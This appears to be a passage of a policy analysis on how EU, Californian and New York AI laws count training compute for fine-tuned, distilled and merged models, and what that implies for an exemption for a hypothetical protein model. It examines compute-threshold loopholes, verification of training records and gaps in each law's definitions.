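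Secure chips that sign a record of their own work could replace some of these visits, but *OVIG* notes that the chips can still be attacked through the machines around them. Zero-knowledge proofs would be better in principle because they let a developer prove that it followed a procedure without revealing the data or weights. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes this work as early formalization and prototypes. Liu and Sharma cite one such system that needs just under a second per training step for a model with 10 million parameters, and the protein model has 800 times as many.

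Committing to hashes still requires some trust. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) describes a ledger that records a hash of the random starting weights and every later entry, but the ledger doesn't check that the training was done correctly. Two rival governments could exchange such ledgers immediately without revealing any secrets, then open selected parts in a trusted cluster once they had built one. Laboratories would have to keep the underlying files until then.

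The register of older models raises the same problem, because a government would have to let its rival examine each model it wanted to list. It could keep a model secret instead, but then nobody could use that model as the ancestor of an exempt one.

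## How the EU, California and New York treat derived models

The European Union, California and New York require developers of large general models to document them, assess their dangers and report incidents, but they don't forbid training. Each law's requirements depend partly on how much computation went into a model, so lawmakers had to decide whether computation used for an earlier model counts towards a later one. Those decisions are the closest existing law comes to a rule about which earlier models a model was derived from.

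### The EU's test of what a model can produce

The EU's AI Act regulates "general-purpose" models, which show significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model is probably general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or can generate images or video from text. The Commission chose these outputs mainly because language lets a model communicate, store knowledge and reason, which gives it a wider range of abilities than any other kind of output.

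Most biological models would fall outside this category. The Commission gives no protein example, but it discusses a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP to predict the weather. That model can't generate text, speech, images or video, and it performs only a narrow set of tasks, so it isn't general-purpose. A protein model that outputs only amino acids looks much the same. The rule has exceptions in both directions: a speech-transcription model can pass the test and still be too narrow, while an unusually general model can fail the test and still fall under the Act. (The guidelines explain how the Commission will enforce the Act, but only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret it authoritatively.)

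A data-domain exemption would depend on a model's training data, whereas the Commission mostly assesses a model's outputs. Either test could miss that a model was derived from a general-purpose one. For example, a developer could retrain a chatbot on proteins and reduce its output layer to the twenty amino-acid letters. The model could no longer write English, but most of the weights that once processed English would remain. If the chatbot's weights were public, anyone could try restoring the old output layer.

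A model's ancestors matter more when the Commission adds up its training computation. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", which brings extra duties, if its cumulative training computation exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. Recital 111 of the Act includes "pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning" in that total (quoted in Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025, *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*). The total for a protein model that started from a general checkpoint would therefore probably include the computation used to pretrain that checkpoint.

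The recital covers less of a teacher model's history. If a general model with 70 billion parameters generated all 400 billion amino-acid tokens for the hypothetical protein model, this would take about 5.6 × 10²² FLOP, nearly three times as much as the student's own training. The recital appears to count both the generation and the student's training, but it doesn't mention the teacher's pretraining, which took 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in the earlier example. Pistillo and Villalobos conclude that the Act does not address model reuse, which seems right for the teacher's own training but not for the data it generates.

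### One third of the original computation

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, someone who modifies another company's general-purpose model takes on that company's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training computation.

Few scientific models would come close to the one-third threshold. The general checkpoint in the protein example took 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP to pretrain, so a laboratory could train it on 5 trillion amino-acid tokens before reaching a third of that. The declared run of 400 billion tokens used 2.7% of the original computation. FutureHouse's chemistry training for ether0 used roughly 0.5% of the computation used to pretrain Mistral Small, if the earlier estimate of that pretraining is right.

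A modifier who can't know or estimate the original computation uses a fixed threshold instead, according to the law firm Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives this threshold as a third of 10²³ FLOP for ordinary general-purpose models and a third of 10²⁵ for those with systemic risk. Under the lower threshold, the protein laboratory would reach the limit after about 690 billion tokens. It could train about seven times as long if it knew how much computation was used to train the ancestor model, so in this case a developer benefits from finding out where its model came from.

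Even a modifier that passes the threshold has to document only its changes and the new training data, unless the original model has systemic risk. This spares small companies from describing training they never saw. It also divides a model's history among several companies, so an inspector would need to collect documents from each.

The Act's closest equivalent to a declaration of lineage is the public summary of training content that every provider of a general-purpose model must publish. In the Commission's template, providers name the earlier general-purpose models they modified and the models that generated their synthetic data. An exemption could require the same information. But the Act requires it only from laboratories whose finished model is general-purpose, so most protein laboratories wouldn't have to provide it.

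According to the FAQ, full enforcement, including fines, starts on 2 August 2026. Providers that put their models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so inspectors may not yet be able to get proper documents for many of the general models that laboratories build on.

### California's two definitions

California's SB 53 became law in September 2025. Its text, archived in AGORA's collection of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a foundation model as one trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output, and adaptable to many tasks. A foundation model is a "frontier model" if its training uses more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes the original training run, later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and "other material modifications the developer applies to a preceding foundation model".

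An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, treated modified models differently. The legislature passed it in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million. It also covered any model made by fine-tuning one of these with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost above $10 million.

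Suppose a developer trained a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and then fine-tuned it with another 5 × 10²⁵. On Pistillo and Villalobos's reading, SB 1047 would not have covered the fine-tuned model, because the starting model was below the threshold. SB 53 counts both amounts, which total 1.4 × 10²⁶, so the fine-tuned model is a frontier model.

SB 1047 reached further in other respects, because its category of "covered model derivative" included unmodified copies of a covered model, copies with changes other than fine-tuning, and copies combined with other software. A California State Assembly committee analysis defines fine-tuning as adjusting a trained model's weights by exposing it to additional data. Averaging two models' weights uses no data, so it probably would not have counted as fine-tuning. A small program that passed questions to either a covered chatbot or a protein model might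 have counted as combining the chatbot with other software. All three kinds of derivative were included regardless of how much computation the change took, so the category could have covered merges.

The wording on light fine-tuning was probably a drafting mistake. In Pistillo and Villalobos's summary, a fine-tuned copy below the limit of 3 × 10²⁵ operations was a derivative if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Taken literally, this would have covered an unmodified copy of a frontier model but not a copy that a biologist had retrained for $13,000. Pistillo and Villalobos, however, treat every fine-tuned copy below the limit as a derivative.

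SB 1047 also wouldn't have applied to many distilled models. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest that its clause on copies modified in ways other than fine-tuning could have included distillation, but a student model that starts from random weights isn't a copy of its teacher.

SB 53 has a different gap. Most of its duties fall on a "frontier developer", a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough computation to train a frontier model. If a university retrained a company's frontier model on proteins, the earlier training might count towards the model's total computation, but the university would not have used that computation itself. If the company did the same retraining, it would have used all of the computation itself. The two protein models could have identical weights, but only the company's would have a developer with those duties. This makes some sense for a law aimed at large companies,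 but an exemption based on capability would have to treat the two models alike.

California may change these definitions. The California Department of Technology has until 1 January 2027 to recommend updates, according to its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, and under the law it must prefer definitions that outsiders can verify. A definition based on a model's ancestry would be hard for outsiders to verify unless developers had to keep training records.

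### New York's lost distillation clause

New York briefly had a law that explicitly covered distilled models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025. According to the law firm Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026), the act's definition of a frontier model included models distilled from one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, if the distillation cost more than $5 million in computation.

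New York later amended its law to remove distillation from the definition, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) confirms. The governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a client alert from the law firm Wiley. The amending text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals the original article and substitutes definitions that match those in California's SB 53 almost word for word. New York appears to have dropped the distillation clause to match California, so its removal isn't evidence that lawmakers had found distillation harmless.

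The dropped clause would have been a weak model for an exemption. At $2.50 per hour for an H100 chip, $5 million buys about 7 × 10²⁴ operations by the MIRI commentary's estimate. That is nearly 400 times as many as the protein run used, and the protein run would cost about $13,000. By the same estimate, DeepSeek could have trained its 32-billion-parameter student for around $1,000, though generating the teacher's solutions would have cost extra.

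The definition of distillation was also too narrow. It applied only when a larger model, or its output, was used to train a smaller one "with similar or equivalent capabilities". A protein model trained using a chatbot doesn't have the chatbot's capabilities, at least on the surface, so its developer could argue that no distillation had taken place. By Skadden's description, the clause also covered only one generation of distillation. A model distilled from another distilled model would fall outside it, because training the first distilled model would have used far fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

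The amended act's exemption for science depends on who does the work. It exempts accredited colleges and universities in New York when they do academic research on AI models, whatever data they use.

### The protein model under current law

None of the three laws would do much about the 8-billion-parameter protein model. The table applies them to its four possible histories.

| History | EU AI Act | SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act |
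|---|---|---|
| Random start, natural proteins | Not general-purpose | Not a foundation model |
| General checkpoint | Pretraining probably counts, for a total of 7.4 × 10²³ FLOP, but the model is outside unless it still has broad abilities | Pretraining probably counts, but the total is less than 1% of the threshold |
| General teacher | Generating data probably counts, but the teacher's own training doesn't | No rule about teachers |
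| Merge with a general model | The result may well be general-purpose, but the merge uses far too little computation to make its author a provider | A merge may be a "material modification", but the total is still far too small |

Suppose the protein model started from a general model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The protein model's total compute would then exceed every threshold, but that would not settle whether the laws applied. California and New York would still have to decide whether it was a foundation model, because its ancestor was trained on a broad data set but the finished model isn't designed for general output. In the EU, the Commission would again ask whether the model could do many different tasks. A model whose general abilities were dormant would probably fall outside all three laws until somebody restored those abilities.

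These results don't mean that the laws are badly written. If SB 53 misses a model, its developer publishes fewer documents, whereas a moratorium that wrongly exempts a model may allow training that it was meant to prevent.

### Loopholes in computation thresholds

Pistillo and Villalobos studied ways to get a more capable model without passing a training compute threshold. They compared the AI Act with SB 1047 and with Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed in October 2023. The order required companies to report to the federal government models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

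| Technique | Estimated effect | Proposed change |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Adding 14.4% more computation lowers a model's error by 2% | Count fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original computation |
| Reuse, including distillation | Up to about ten times less computation | Lower the thresholds tenfold, or cover every student whose teacher exceeds the threshold |
| Expansion | 20–76% less computation | Lower the thresholds to a half, or to a fifth for extra caution |
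| More computation per answer | 100 to 1,000 times more per answer replaces about 100 times as much training | Add the equivalent amount of training to the total |

In expansion, a developer copies a small model's weights into part of a larger network and continues training. The last technique has little to do with whether one model is derived from another. It uses more computation when people run the model, for example by letting it try a problem many times.

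The 15% rule would apply to one round of fine-tuning or several together, so a developer couldn't avoid it by splitting the work. Pistillo and Villalobos wanted to separate ordinary fine-tuning, which typically takes less than 1% of the original computation, from retraining under another name. They looked for the smallest increase in computation that would measurably improve a model. From the 2022 Chinchilla study of how language models improve with scale, they estimated that random variation in a model's error is about 1%, so a 2% improvement would be reliable. They then calculated

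new computation / old computation = 0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144.

This calculation assumes that enough training could reduce the error to zero, but the Chinchilla formula includes a constant for error that training can't remove, because nobody can predict text perfectly. For the Chinchilla model, the formula gives an error of about 1.94, of which 1.69 is the constant. Reducing the total by 2% would mean removing about 16% of the remaining 0.25, which would take roughly three times as much computation, not 14% more. The 15% figure is therefore better understood as a practical compromise than as the point where new abilities appear.

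Small amounts of training can also have large effects. Pistillo and Villalobos cite UL2R, a method that greatly improved language models on some tasks by adding only 0.1% to 1% to the original computation. One of their examples seems wrong. They say that the rule would make models trained with 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations subject to the American threshold, but adding 15% to such a model gives only about 1.7 × 10²⁵.

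The tenfold adjustment for reuse is also a rough figure. In one set of experiments that Pistillo and Villalobos plot, the best distilled models needed 60% less computation than ordinary ones, a 2.5-fold reduction. At the other extreme, they cite a student model called MiniMA that used one-fiftieth as much computation as its teacher. Some of their other examples compare model sizes instead of training computation. They acknowledge that their estimates come from experiments that weren't designed to measure these savings, and they call for more research.

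Their alternative for reuse would cover any student whose teacher was above the threshold, however small the student was. Nobody would have to estimate how much compute the student saved by learning from the teacher. The rule would also apply to a developer who trained a powerful teacher, never released it, and sold only its students, provided regulators could find the teacher. But like New York's original clause, it would need to cover students of students.

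For a protein model, the size of the adjustment to the amount of computation is unknown, because most of the evidence on distillation comes from student models that do the same kind of work as their teachers. A general teacher model might save a protein laboratory ten times as much computation or none. For an exemption, it matters more whether the student also learned to do general work, and adjusting the amount of computation would not show this.

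### "Primarily" biological data

Executive Order 14110, which President Donald Trump revoked in January 2025, also set a reporting threshold based on the domain of the training data. Companies had to report any model trained "using primarily biological sequence data" with more than 10²³ operations, a thousandth of the ordinary threshold. The order used the same kind of category as an exemption for scientific AI would, but to make the rule stricter.

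The order didn't define "primarily", so a laboratory could choose whichever measure of its training data suited it. If it trained a model from random weights on 400 billion amino-acid tokens and 390 billion tokens of English, proteins would make up 51% of the tokens but only about 20% of the characters, because an amino-acid token is one character long and an English token is about four.

It was also unclear whether earlier training counted. If the protein model started from the general checkpoint, its final run used only biological data but took 1.9 × 10²² operations, below the special threshold. Its whole history took 7.4 × 10²³ operations, above the threshold, but amino acids made up less than 3% of the tokens. The special threshold would therefore not have applied whether regulators looked at only the final run or the whole history. It would have applied only if they combined the data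 from the final run with the computation from the whole history.

GPT-4b micro would have been just as awkward to classify, because the order didn't specify whether written descriptions and protein structures were sequence data.

The word "primarily" would be much more dangerous in an exemption than it was in the executive order. A developer who added English text to escape the order's stricter threshold would still have faced the ordinary one, but an exemption for primarily biological data would let a developer add English text and stay exempt. The 390 billion English tokens in the example are nearly 50 for each of the model's 8 billion parameters, which is enough to train a usable general language model.

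### Using a fraction of computation to cut off ancestry

The EU's one third and Pistillo and Villalobos's 15% measure how much a later developer added to a model. To grant an exemption, a regulator has to establish how much of the earlier model is left, which tends to fall as the later developer adds more. Neither fraction can therefore be used directly as the cut-off for ignoring an ancestor that later training has made unimportant.

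The protein run used 2.7% of its ancestor's computation, which is too little to give the laboratory duties under either rule. For an exemption, such a small fraction is a concern, because a short protein run is less likely to have erased the ancestor's language ability. If the ancestor had used a hundred times as much computation, the fraction would fall to 0.027% and the laboratory would be even further from having duties, although its model might have inherited much more capability.

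A cut-off for ancestry would have to work the other way round, disregarding a general ancestor only after a large amount of later training. It might, for example, require as much computation on proteins as the ancestor used in pretraining. Here that would take 15 trillion amino-acid tokens, far more than the MIRI draft would allow for retraining an older model without a carve-out.

Nobody knows whether that would be enough. Developers could also comply without changing the model much, because the number of operations in a training step doesn't depend on the learning rate. A laboratory could process all 15 trillion tokens at a learning rate close to zero, use the required computation and finish with nearly the same weights it started with.

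Missing information also matters differently under the two kinds of rule. Under SB 53, a regulator who can't show that a model's total training compute exceeds 10²⁶ operations can't treat it as a frontier model, so gaps in the record help the developer. If an exemption worked the same way, the laboratories with the least complete records would find it easiest to get.
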